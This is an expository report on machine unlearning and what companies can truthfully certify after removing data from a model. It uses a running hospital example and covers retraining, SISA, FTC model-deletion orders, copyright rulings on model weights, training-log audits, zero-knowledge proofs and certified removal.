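| We deleted the data files, or the whole model | Items destroyed | A backup copy survives |
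| We retrained the model without the data | Items destroyed, namely the data and the old weights | The new training run started from the old weights |
| The model is statistically close to a retrained one | Information reduced | Someone with the weights can tell the model apart from retrained ones |
| The model no longer outputs the data or answers questions on the subject | Information reduced or capability lost, but only for people who send prompts | A reworded prompt gets the answer |
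| People with the model are no better able to cause harm | Capability lost | People with the model complete a harmful task faster than people without it |

The claim that a model no longer answers questions is the hardest to match to a target, because it leaves out who is asking and why the answers matter. A hospital probably wants a disclosure claim if the questions are about a patient's illness, while a government probably wants a capability claim if they are about growing a dangerous virus. A company might offer both the same evidence, a batch of prompts that the model failed to answer.

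Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, compared the common tests of unlearning and found that many measure only this kind of failure. One is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which a lower score counts as success. A low score is direct evidence that the model answers those questions badly, but weaker evidence that people using the model are less able to cause harm, because that also depends on what they already know and can find elsewhere. Other tests compare the model's wording with a reference answer and treat less overlap as better forgetting. A model that refuses every question does very well on such a test, although a model that had never seen the data would probably get some answers partly right.

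Researchers also disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for removing the influence of specified training data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from data outside the forget set. The company could therefore use the word as one group recommends and mislead a reader who follows the other.

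### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues divide unlearning methods into removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the effect of training data on the weights, so it requires a list of the data to remove. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, and it can cover information that isn't in any single record. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, give the example of a dataset with two sentences, one saying that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and the other that John's house is in Washington, DC. A model could infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but neither sentence states this, so there is no record of it to delete.

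A company can suppress outputs by training the model further, for example to reply "I don't know". It can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter between the model and the user. Gray and Smith report that researchers at a July 2025 meeting with data-protection regulators agreed that most developers used filters. Retraining models or editing their weights to unlearn data was still mainly a research topic.

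Some methods are hard to classify as removal or suppression, and for a certificate their result matters more than their purpose. Gradient ascent, for example, runs the usual training step in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the text of the forget set less probable. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) list it under removal in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, because that is its purpose, but they note growing evidence that it may work more like suppression. Yoon and colleagues list it under suppression, since making a text less probable doesn't make the model match one that never trained on it.

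Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. In the hospital's case, they might look like this:

1. Suppressing outputs doesn't remove training data. A filter that blocks patients' names leaves the records' influence on every diagnosis in place.
2. Removing training data doesn't reliably suppress outputs. A model that has never seen a patient's phone number may still generate it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.
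3. A model isn't the same thing as its outputs. A user could type in a patient's age and address, and a model retrained without her record might still infer her illness from what it learned about similar people.
4. Outputs aren't the same thing as their uses. An insurer could use an accurate list of early symptoms to turn away applicants.
5. Unlearning can affect more than its target. If the hospital had treated most of the malaria cases in the training data, removing its records could make the model miss malaria in other hospitals' patients.

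### Retraining without the records

The most direct way to remove the records is to delete them from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers use the result, the retraining baseline, to judge methods that need less computation. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so two runs on the same data usually produce different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define a record as unlearned if training with it and then applying the unlearning method produces each possible model with the same probability as training without it. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Methods that only approximate the baseline need a bound on the remaining difference, such as (ε, δ)-indistinguishability.

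Bourtoule and colleagues write that retraining gives the data's owner "a certificate" of removal, but they assume the company is honest. The weights don't show which data produced them, so the hospital has to trust the training run or find someone to inspect it. Even a complete log of the run might not prove that the hospital's records were left out. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites a proof that, under idealised conditions, two datasets with no records in common can produce the same sequence of weight changes. A company could then train on the hospital's records and show the hospital a log that omits them.

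Retraining a large model for every deletion request would take an enormous amount of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce that amount with a scheme called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Suppose the company divides its records at random into 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. The 20 models then vote on each diagnosis. If the company has to delete a patient's record, it retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

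The company can save more work by dividing each shard into, say, 50 slices. It trains on slice 1 and saves the weights, continues on slices 1 and 2 and saves them again, and so on until it has added all 50. If the patient's record is in slice 40, the company returns to the weights it saved after slice 39 and repeats the rest of the training without the record. For a randomly placed record, this takes on average about two-thirds of the training for that shard, or roughly 3% of the work of retraining all 20 models.

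The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they affect more shards. Eight random requests would typically affect six or seven of the 20. With this set-up, Bourtoule and colleagues unlearned eight records from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the scheme was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The correct category also dropped out of the model's top five predictions for an additional 19.45% of pictures, apparently because each shard contained too few examples. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two percentage points, but the guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards.

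Using more shards means each deletion takes less computation, but there are more models to train and maintain. A later survey, *SoK* (2026), concludes that this trade-off limits the use of sharding for large models.

Random sharding would help the hospital little, because its 10,000 records would be spread across all 20 shards. If the company instead gave each of its twenty client hospitals a separate shard, it could discard the departing hospital's model and combine the votes of the other nineteen without retraining. The company would have to choose this arrangement before training, and each model would learn from only one hospital's patients.

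SISA also adds to what a company must destroy to support a destruction claim. In the example with slice 40, the 11 sets of weights saved after slices 40 to 50 all depend on the patient's record, so the company has to destroy all of them.

### What a retrained model can still know

CommonCanvas, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, shows that retraining without certain images may not stop a model from drawing what they depict. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that its developers trained it on about 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse on certain conditions. Bogen and colleagues treat it as an example of perfect removal, because the training data included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. When they entered the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model still drew a recognisable Mickey. The training data did include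 people's own photographs of the character, such as snapshots from Disney World, and these were enough for the model to learn to draw him.

Alkhatib and colleagues also got a CommonCanvas model to draw SpongeBob SquarePants. A company could truthfully certify to Disney that it had not trained on any unlicensed Disney pictures, and a court might still find that its model's drawings infringed Disney's copyright. To prevent such drawings only by removing training data, the company might also have to delete the holiday photographs and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice, and it is unclear where it should stop.

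In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with text. They trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the passages.

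Much of this was an inventory failure. For every surviving passage they searched for, the researchers found near-duplicates in the original data that the filter had missed. When they deleted all stretches of text that had even five consecutive tokens in common with a passage, the share that survived fell to about 1%, and many of those were predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals. The hospital's records could survive in the same way if a doctor had pasted part of a discharge summary into a referral letter to another hospital in the pool. The company would delete the summary but keep the letter, believing that it had retrained without the patient's data.

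Even with a perfect inventory, removing one hospital's records wouldn't remove everything the model has learned about a disease. If the hospital's records include 50 ordinary tuberculosis cases and the other nineteen hospitals' records include 5,000, a model retrained without the 50 will probably still diagnose most of those 50 patients correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that untraining records the model never memorised requires no change to it. Making the model behave as if it had never been trained on tuberculosis would mean removing the influence of every example of it in the training data, and the company may be unable to list them all.

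The baseline can also require the model to lose more than the ability to repeat the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another firm's model. If this made the company's model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement. A model that only refused to answer the original questions would therefore not match the baseline. Similarly, the inpatient records made the Yale model better at diagnosis. If the company had no other patient data and its "unlearned" model kept that improvement, the hospital would have good reason to think the records still influenced the model.

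### Certifying outputs instead

Since a retrained model can still produce unwanted material, Alkhatib and colleagues think companies should certify outputs. The company and the hospital would agree on how to grade the model's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The company would then guarantee that

Pr[acceptable answer on the retained data] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[unacceptable answer on the forgotten data] ≥ β,

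where α and β are numbers they choose in advance. "Acceptable" here means the kind of answer the model should keep giving on other data, such as one that reproduces details from a record. With β = 0.99, the model would reproduce details from the hospital's records in at most 1% of answers to prompts about them. Anyone with suitable test data could check this without a retrained model for comparison.

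A limit like this is easier for a hospital to understand than a bound on probabilities over sets of weights. But if users sent 100,000 such prompts, the model could disclose details 1,000 times without breaching it. The guarantee also normally holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which is unlikely when someone is trying to extract a record. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest statistical methods that allow for some change in the prompts.

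They also argue that closeness to a retrained model's weights guarantees little about behaviour. In one experiment, they changed a well-known image model's weights by at most 2% overall, and its accuracy fell by 19.5 percentage points. This is a good reason not to certify a model by the distance between its weights and a retrained model's. The objection doesn't apply to (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which also covers the answers the model might give.

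### Three certificates for the hospital

To the hospital that wants to leave the pool of twenty, the company could offer a destruction certificate:

> By March 31 we destroyed every copy of the hospital's inpatient records that we or our subcontractors held, including backups, and every set of weights we had computed from those records. We trained the model now in service from Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B, using only the other nineteen hospitals' records.

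The claim would be false if an engineer still had a spreadsheet of the records, or if a server still held weights saved halfway through the old training run. It would also be false if the company had used the old model to write training examples for the new one, because the new weights would then depend indirectly on the hospital's records. It could be true even if the new model was just as good at diagnosis as the old one.

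A capability certificate might read:

> As of March 31, our engineers could not, within six months and with $100,000 of computing, build a model that gets the first diagnosis right for more than 50% of the 2,000 test patients, using public data and everything else we hold.

The company might be unable to sign this certificate even after destroying everything it promised to destroy. If the other nineteen hospitals' records were enough to reach 54%, the certificate would be false from the start. It would also be false if the company could download a better general model that scored 51%.

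A disclosure certificate would have to name the protected fact, which here is whether the hospital treated a particular person:

> No one can use our model's outputs or weights to raise or lower the odds that a given person was a patient at the hospital by more than 10%.

The certificate would be false if the model completed real patients' notes noticeably more accurately than other people's. Clumsy suppression could also make it false. If the model answered questions about most people but refused to discuss one woman, a user might reasonably conclude that she had been a patient. The certificate could still be true if the model correctly guessed a patient's illness from her symptoms, as long as it did so equally well for people the hospital had never treated.

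The hospital also has to check which certificate the company's evidence supports. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: forgetting the requested data, keeping other abilities, not revealing which data the company had removed, and giving the company evidence to show the person who asked. No method met all four. In the paper, this evidence is a score that compares the drop in the requested data's probability from the original model to the unlearned one with the change for retained data.

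Their remedy is to train the unlearned model further to widen this gap where it is too small. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The resulting audit score matched that of a retrained model. But the original model, which trained on the requested data, has to stay in service to write the drafts, so a company using this method could show the hospital an excellent audit score but could not sign the destruction certificate.

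### Where suppression may be legally sufficient

The law may not require removal in every case. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how widely Google had to delist search results, that is, stop showing certain links when someone searches for a person's name. Bogen and colleagues explain that Google had to delist the links on its search pages for EU member states and take any measures needed to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users there from reaching them through such a search. It didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. By analogy, a company might meet some requests by stopping its model from answering questions about a named person.

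The analogy with delisting is stronger for a model that learned about someone from public web pages than for one trained on hospital records. Delisting leaves the original page online, where other people may have a legitimate interest in reading it. Nobody has a comparable interest in the company's copy of confidential records after its contract has ended.

Some laws also make exceptions when deletion would take disproportionate effort. Bogen and colleagues think that destroying an entire model at one person's request would probably go further than the GDPR's right to erasure requires. How that right applies to models is still debated. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators could ask whether a company took reasonable steps, such as removing the records it could identify and suppressing related outputs, without expecting perfect results. A company can certify such steps more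 easily than any of the three claims because the steps are past events that an auditor can check.

Suppression is much less likely to be enough if the law forbids using the data. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that guarantees about outputs may not meet such a requirement. If patients never agreed to let the company train on their records, filtering the model's outputs doesn't undo that use. Retraining without the records might satisfy the law, even if the new model could still infer some patients' illnesses from data it was allowed to use.

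A filter can also conflict with a duty to delete, because the company may have to keep a list of the hospital's patients' names to block answers about them.

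## Treating unlearning as destruction of a copy

If the software company withdraws its diagnostic model and wipes every file containing the weights, it can make an ordinary destruction claim about the model, as it could for any other file. Nobody has to work out what the model learned from the hospital's records, because all of it is gone. The company still needs a complete list of copies and a wipe that works, as it would for a folder of patient notes.

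Unlearning fits this pattern less well because the company wants to keep the model and destroy only what came from the hospital. US regulators have mostly avoided that problem by demanding that companies delete the whole model.

### Orders to delete whole models

The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy, called algorithmic disgorgement, to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. According to the law journal Jotwell, the company had to delete the data it had collected from consumers and any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from that data. Cambridge Analytica had already closed by then. The first operating business that had to delete its models under this remedy seems to have been Everalbum, in 2021.

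The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users of its Ever photo app without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete those photos. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from a face) made without the user's consent, along with any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep any of this material, Everalbum had to describe in the statement what it was keeping and why, then swear a further statement once it had deleted the material.

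The destruction clause in *Bartz v. Anthropic* has no such requirement to list what the company keeps. Under the Everalbum order, the FTC could also demand records and interview any staff who agreed to talk. But the order didn't provide for an outside expert to search Everalbum's servers, so the sworn statements were still the company's declarations about itself. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* describes a letter to an advocacy group in which the FTC promised to publish the compliance report due after a year.

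Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement to delete models an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier privacy cases, and both had kept the algorithms they developed with the data. The FTC later included deletion of data or algorithms in settlements with Weight Watchers, Amazon and General Motors, among others. In December 2023 it applied the remedy to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in a case about allegedly discriminatory use of AI. The legal scholar Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the remedy is often inappropriate, partly because regulators now invoke it when the harm comes from how somebody uses a model rather than how the developer made it.

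The FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference on March 30, 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. That same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, that didn't require them to delete anything. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had not required deletion either.

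### Clarifai's two statements

The OkCupid case still led to a deletion certificate from Clarifai, a maker of facial-recognition software that the FTC hadn't accused of anything. In 2014 Clarifai asked OkCupid for data, and OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos along with demographic and location details. Some of OkCupid's executives were investors in Clarifai. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such sharing, and the site set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

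Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that after the settlement, on April 7, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had deleted any models trained on the data and hadn't shared the data with third parties. The certificate to the FTC therefore covered the photos, while the assurance about the models went to Trahan, who couldn't inspect Clarifai's servers and whose office passed it on to the press.

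Clarifai didn't respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use, which could have been up to 12 years. The word "any" makes the assurance hard to test. It would be true whether Clarifai had deleted forty commercial models or one old research model, and arguably even if it had no such model left to delete. The Everalbum order at least defined which models counted. If the FTC does use the remedy less, more assurances about deleted models may look like Clarifai's, with the company choosing the wording and the recipient.

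### Descendants of a deleted model

Companies usually build new models from existing ones, so models derived from a deleted model may remain. Suppose a company trains model A on the photos in 2014. In 2017 it fine-tunes A on licensed pictures and calls the result B. In 2020 it trains a smaller model, C, to imitate B's answers (distillation). It also sells a copy of B to a customer. Then it deletes A and certifies that it has deleted "any models trained on the photos".

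B was made by further adjusting A's weights, so most readers would expect the certificate to cover it. But an engineer who thinks of B as "the model trained on licensed pictures" might leave it out in good faith. C is harder to classify. It may share no weights with A or B, and it never processed an OkCupid photo, but it learned to recognise faces from a model that had learned from those photos. The company doesn't hold the customer's copy of B.

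The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) raised the question of derived models soon after the Everalbum settlement. The phrase "in whole or in part" in that order seems to cover B. Whether it covers C depends on whether training on B's answers counts as using the photos. The order bound Everalbum, its staff, and anyone working with them who knew about it. A customer who had bought the software years earlier in good faith was probably not bound.

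Clarifai said that it hadn't shared the data with third parties, but that doesn't rule out its having shared the models. It sells facial-recognition technology and has had contracts with the US military, so customers could have received a model trained on the photos, or one derived from such a model. There is no public evidence that they did. The Next Web notes that it is unknown whether the models survive elsewhere through licensing or derived models.

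A search of the company's own servers could also miss descendants. An engineer can find exact copies of a weights file by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. But fine-tuning changes the hash, and so does rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which leaves the model working almost as before. To find descendants reliably, the company needs a record of each model's starting weights, its training data, any other model whose answers it learned to imitate, and everyone who received a copy. Few recipients of a deletion letter could reconstruct this record themselves.

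Even a perfect record wouldn't determine how far the deletion should go. The photos might have almost no influence on a model five generations removed from A, yet part of its development would still trace back to them. The regulator has to choose where to stop, and the certificate should state that choice.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Deleting a whole model also destroys what it learned from everyone else. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that regulators should match the remedy to the severity of the harm, requiring targeted unlearning in some cases and deletion of the model in others. Targeted unlearning might seem fairer to the nineteen hospitals that want to keep the pooled model. But if the company says it has destroyed the departing hospital's data this way, it implies that the weights contained something that counts as a copy of that data.

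In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can be a copy. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, on its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. However, it held that the file would have to contain, or have once contained, a copy of a photograph, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

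The Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely word for word, in reply to simple prompts. The court reasoned that the lyrics had been in the training data and that the answers matched them too closely for coincidence, so the weights must contain the lyrics in some form. Storing them as probabilities spread across many weights still counted as reproduction, because copyright law covers reproduction in any form and a machine could make the lyrics readable again. The court treated the copy in the weights and the copy in the answer as separate infringements.

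GEMA won again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno (*Nach Erfolg gegen OpenAI*, 2026). *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in the six compositions in the case by copying them for training, memorising them in the model and offering the model to the public, and through the model's outputs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. These formats discard some detail, and a computer has to decode them, but a JPEG of a photograph is still a copy of the photograph.

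The comparison is reasonable for a work that the model has memorised. A song of 2,000 characters compresses to perhaps 4,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, this would use the storage capacity of about 1,100 weights, a negligible share of a model with 8 billion. A model is therefore too small to hold a complete copy of its training data but has room for copies of particular songs. The comparison is much less apt for deletion. Deleting one JPEG leaves every other picture on the disk intact, but the weights that store a song also help the model do other things.

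The Suno ruling may not contradict the one in Getty's case as directly as The Freelance claims, because the two courts had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output lyrics, whereas Getty argued only that making the model had involved copying its photographs, not that the weights stored them. An English court might well find a copy in a model that reproduced whole songs.

For now the two rulings support different certificates. Under the Munich court's approach, OpenAI couldn't truthfully state that it had destroyed all its copies of the nine lyrics if it had only erased the training files or put a filter in front of the model. It would have to change the weights until they no longer contained the lyrics, or stop using the model. Under the High Court's approach, a company whose model has memorised nothing from a photo library could destroy the training files, keep the model,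 and truthfully certify that no copy remained.

The Munich approach also makes it hard to establish that a copy is gone. If a model recites a song, it must contain the song. If it stops reciting the song after unlearning, the weights may no longer contain it, or they may still contain it and the same prompts no longer elicit it. The court didn't need to decide what would prove that a copy is gone, but a company that wants to certify destruction has to decide this.

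Higher courts may change both answers. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Higher German courts can overturn the Munich rulings, which are first-instance decisions. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* covers a case before the EU's Court of Justice about what a model produces. It reports that an adviser to the court thinks Google could be liable if its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright, though the opinion doesn't bind the court. If liability depended only on the responses, a reliable filter could be enough to avoid it, and nobody would have to certify what the weights contain.

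### What a training log can prove

The company can avoid the argument about copies by retraining without the hospital's records. The hospital then needs evidence that the new weights really came from such a run. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither the weights nor a log of the training can provide it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

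1. On a common definition, a model has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced its weights.
2. Each training step averages over a small group of records, and different groups can lead to practically the same adjustment.
3. The same weights can therefore result from a dataset that includes the record and from one that doesn't.
4. Such weights meet the definition even if the company trained on the record and changed nothing afterwards.
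5. A log that lists the data for each step doesn't solve the problem, because the listed data could fit the steps without being the data the company used.
6. An outsider can therefore audit only whether the company carried out a particular procedure, and only if the procedure allows for outside scrutiny.

Suppose two of the twenty hospitals supplied the same X-ray of a shared patient. When one hospital leaves, the company could argue that the other hospital's copy accounts for everything the model learned from it, so the weights don't have to change. Thudi and colleagues ask whether people who accept this argument for identical records would also accept it for different records that have the same effect on training.

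The argument works against any claim that rests on one finished set of weights. It shows that nobody can tell from a single model whether a company has met the stricter definition of exact unlearning from Bourtoule and colleagues. It doesn't refute that definition, which is already about a procedure. Thudi and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, whose guarantee also applies to the procedure.

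The fifth step has attracted most of the replies. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked whether an inspector who repeats the logged training would be fooled. The inspector recomputes each step from the listed data and compares the result with the weights the company saved. Even if the log is honest, the two won't match exactly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can vary between machines.

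Suliman and colleagues measured this ordinary error for several types of network trained on tables, images and text. Existing methods of producing false logs often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who knew the normal level of error could reject such logs. An earlier reply, by Baluta and colleagues, had demanded no error at all. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic unless the inspector has the original hardware and software, though it may be justified when the stakes are high, as with medical data.

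Suliman and colleagues also studied whether a perfect substitute could exist. For simple networks, infinitely many groups of records may lead to exactly the same adjustment, but most of them contain impossible values, such as pixels brighter than pure white. They conjecture that finding a valid substitute may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models, and they call for more research on whether better false logs are possible.

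Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the same question mathematically. They consider all the records that could stand in for a given one while changing the training step by no more than a small tolerance ε, and show that these make up a tiny part of all possible records. Under fairly mild assumptions, the size of this set is at most proportional to

ε^((d−r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a record and r is, roughly, the number of independent ways to change a record that hardly affect the training step. If a patient's record consists of 20 measurements and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times as strict shrinks this limit by a factor of a billion. If r is close to d, the limit is much weaker.

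Dixit and colleagues conclude that a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to be a suitable substitute, and that anyone who used a substitute would probably have to rely on unusual data that statistical tests could detect. The result assumes that records are well spread out, with no large clusters of near-identical ones. Hospital data may not meet this assumption, because clinical notes are full of stock phrases and two hospitals may hold the same referral letter.

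The logical point still holds, since substitutes can exist even if they are rare, but these replies make a training log considerably better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested. Part of the original case for false logs is a proof that applies as the number of records in each step grows without limit, whereas real training runs use a limited number per step.

The replies depend on a very thorough inspection. The company has to save the weights and list the data at every step, and the inspector has to repeat the training on a similar scale. Spot checks would save work but could easily miss one patient. If a run has 10,000 steps and the patient's record affected three of them, an inspector who repeats 100 steps at random has only about a 3% chance of checking one of the three. The inspector would also see everyone else's records, which the other nineteen hospitals might refuse to allow.

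### Zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To apply this to training, the company first publishes a commitment to its data and another to its model. A commitment is a short code that ties the company to specific data or a specific model without revealing it. The company can then prove that running a stated training procedure on the committed data produced the committed model, without revealing either.

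*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to deletion. When a hospital asks the company to remove its records, the company retrains on the remaining data, publishes a commitment to the new model, and proves that the new model came from the reduced dataset. A hidden table marks which data the training must ignore, so the proof doesn't reveal which records the company removed or how many. The table can also mark parts of records, such as the pixels that show a face. The method makes false claims harder by preventing the company from choosing the data for each training step.

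This meets Thudi and colleagues' demand, since the hospital gets evidence that the company carried out a particular procedure. The other hospitals also don't have to show their records to an inspector. The difficulty is that the company has to prove every calculation in the training run, and large models require an enormous number of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method could also cover sharded training such as SISA, which should leave less retraining to prove after each request.

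Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, consider proofs of full retraining impractical and instead prove only that a specified edit was made to the model. In their setting, a company sends a model to people's phones, and each phone adapts it to its owner's private data. If the company later has to remove some of its original training data, it sends every phone an instruction to set certain weights to zero and adjust others to compensate. The phone then proves that it followed the instruction, without revealing its owner's version of the model.

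For a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, producing the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes. Maheri and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten million times as fast as verification based on retraining. The edited classifier recovered about 99% of its accuracy on the owner's data. They also tried the unlearning method on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, which recovered about 70% of its original accuracy. The Yale model is 64 times larger, and the strongest models are far larger still.

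The phone's proof takes little computation because it covers one edit to the weights instead of a whole training run. It establishes only that the phone made the edit correctly. Maheri and colleagues use experiments to test whether the edit made the model forget anything. If a better test later showed that the zeroed weights weren't the important ones, every proof would still be valid even though the data still influenced the models. A proof of full retraining doesn't have this weakness, but nobody can yet produce one for a large model with a reasonable amount of computation.

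Neither kind of proof establishes the inventory condition. The company could give a valid proof about the new model and still keep the old weights on another server. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prevent a company with direct access to the data from secretly passing it on. The hospital would also need to check that the model answering its doctors' questions is the one in the envelope. If the retraining started from an existing model, such as Meta's, the proof covers only the data added afterwards, unless somebody also proves how the starting weights were produced.

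A proof that the hospital's records were left out also doesn't establish that their contents were absent from the remaining data. CommonCanvas learned to draw Mickey Mouse from holiday snapshots, and a proof of its training would have been valid. Wang and colleagues partly address this by requiring the company to prove how closely each retained record's effect on training resembles the deleted record's, and by flagging close matches. One close match might be another hospital's referral letter that quotes a deleted discharge summary. That hospital may be entitled to keep the letter in the pool, and the company's proof would be valid even if the new model could still complete the summary.

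## Treating unlearning as a low-disclosure release

The hospital might not mind how the company produced the new weights, as long as nobody who examines them can tell that the hospital's records were ever in the training data. This is a disclosure claim in which the released material is the model. The company can start from the old weights instead of retraining, provided the new weights reveal almost nothing about the records.

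### Certified removal

The usual formal version of this claim comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data and x the record to remove. The removal method M receives the trained model, the data and x. It performs ε-certified removal if, for every D, every x in D and every set T of possible models,

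e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

A looser version allows a small δ, as differential privacy does, and requires the unlearned and retrained models to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Retraining from scratch achieves ε = 0. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, any result is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than the other.

As with deletion-as-control, a company that trained its model with differential privacy can meet the definition by doing nothing. But a model can also meet it without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps a list of records and gives each new input the label of the most similar record. It exposes its records, but the company can remove any record completely by deleting it from the list.

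Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still fail to meet the definition. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model with a separate weight for each record, which stays at exactly zero if the record is absent. If unlearning reduces one of these weights from 5 to 0.001, the model behaves almost like a retrained one, but anyone who reads the weight can tell that the record was in the training data.

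### How noise hides what is left

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear classifiers, such as a logistic regression that predicts one disease from a patient's measurements. Training such a model means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped (convex) function that measures its errors, called the loss. Removing a patient changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. The method estimates the new lowest point with a single calculation, called a Newton step:

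w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w* stands for the old weights, Δ for the removed record's contribution to the slope, and H for the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. In least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step reaches the new lowest point and ε is 0 without any noise. In logistic regression the step lands slightly off the lowest point, where the loss still has a small slope, and the direction of that slope can reveal something about the removed patient.

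To hide the remaining slope, the company tilts the bowl in a random direction when it first trains the model, by adding b·w to the loss for a random vector b. Someone who sees only the final weights can't tell whether the slope comes from the removed patient or from a slightly different tilt. As with a noisy patient count, the noise limits how much the removal can reveal. If the slope is at most r, and the company draws b with a density proportional to e^(−(ε/r)‖b‖), a shift of size r in b changes the density by at most a factor of e^ε.

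For logistic regression on n records, the worst-case slope is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ sets the penalty on large weights. With 10,001 records, this is 0.01 if λ is 0.1 but 1 if λ is 0.01, so the weaker penalty requires a hundred times as much noise. The company has to add this noise before anyone asks for a deletion. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and smooth, that no record exceeds a fixed size, and that training finds the exact minimum. The worst-case slope also grows in proportion to the number of removals, so noise that gives ε = 0.1 for one removal guarantees only ε = 1 after ten.

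A second Newton step can make the error much smaller. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), when the number of weights p grows along with the number of records, the error shrinks like p^(−0.5) after one step and like p^(−1.5) after two. For 10,000 weights, these factors are a hundredth and a millionth. The company still has to add noise to certify the result, but it could add much less.

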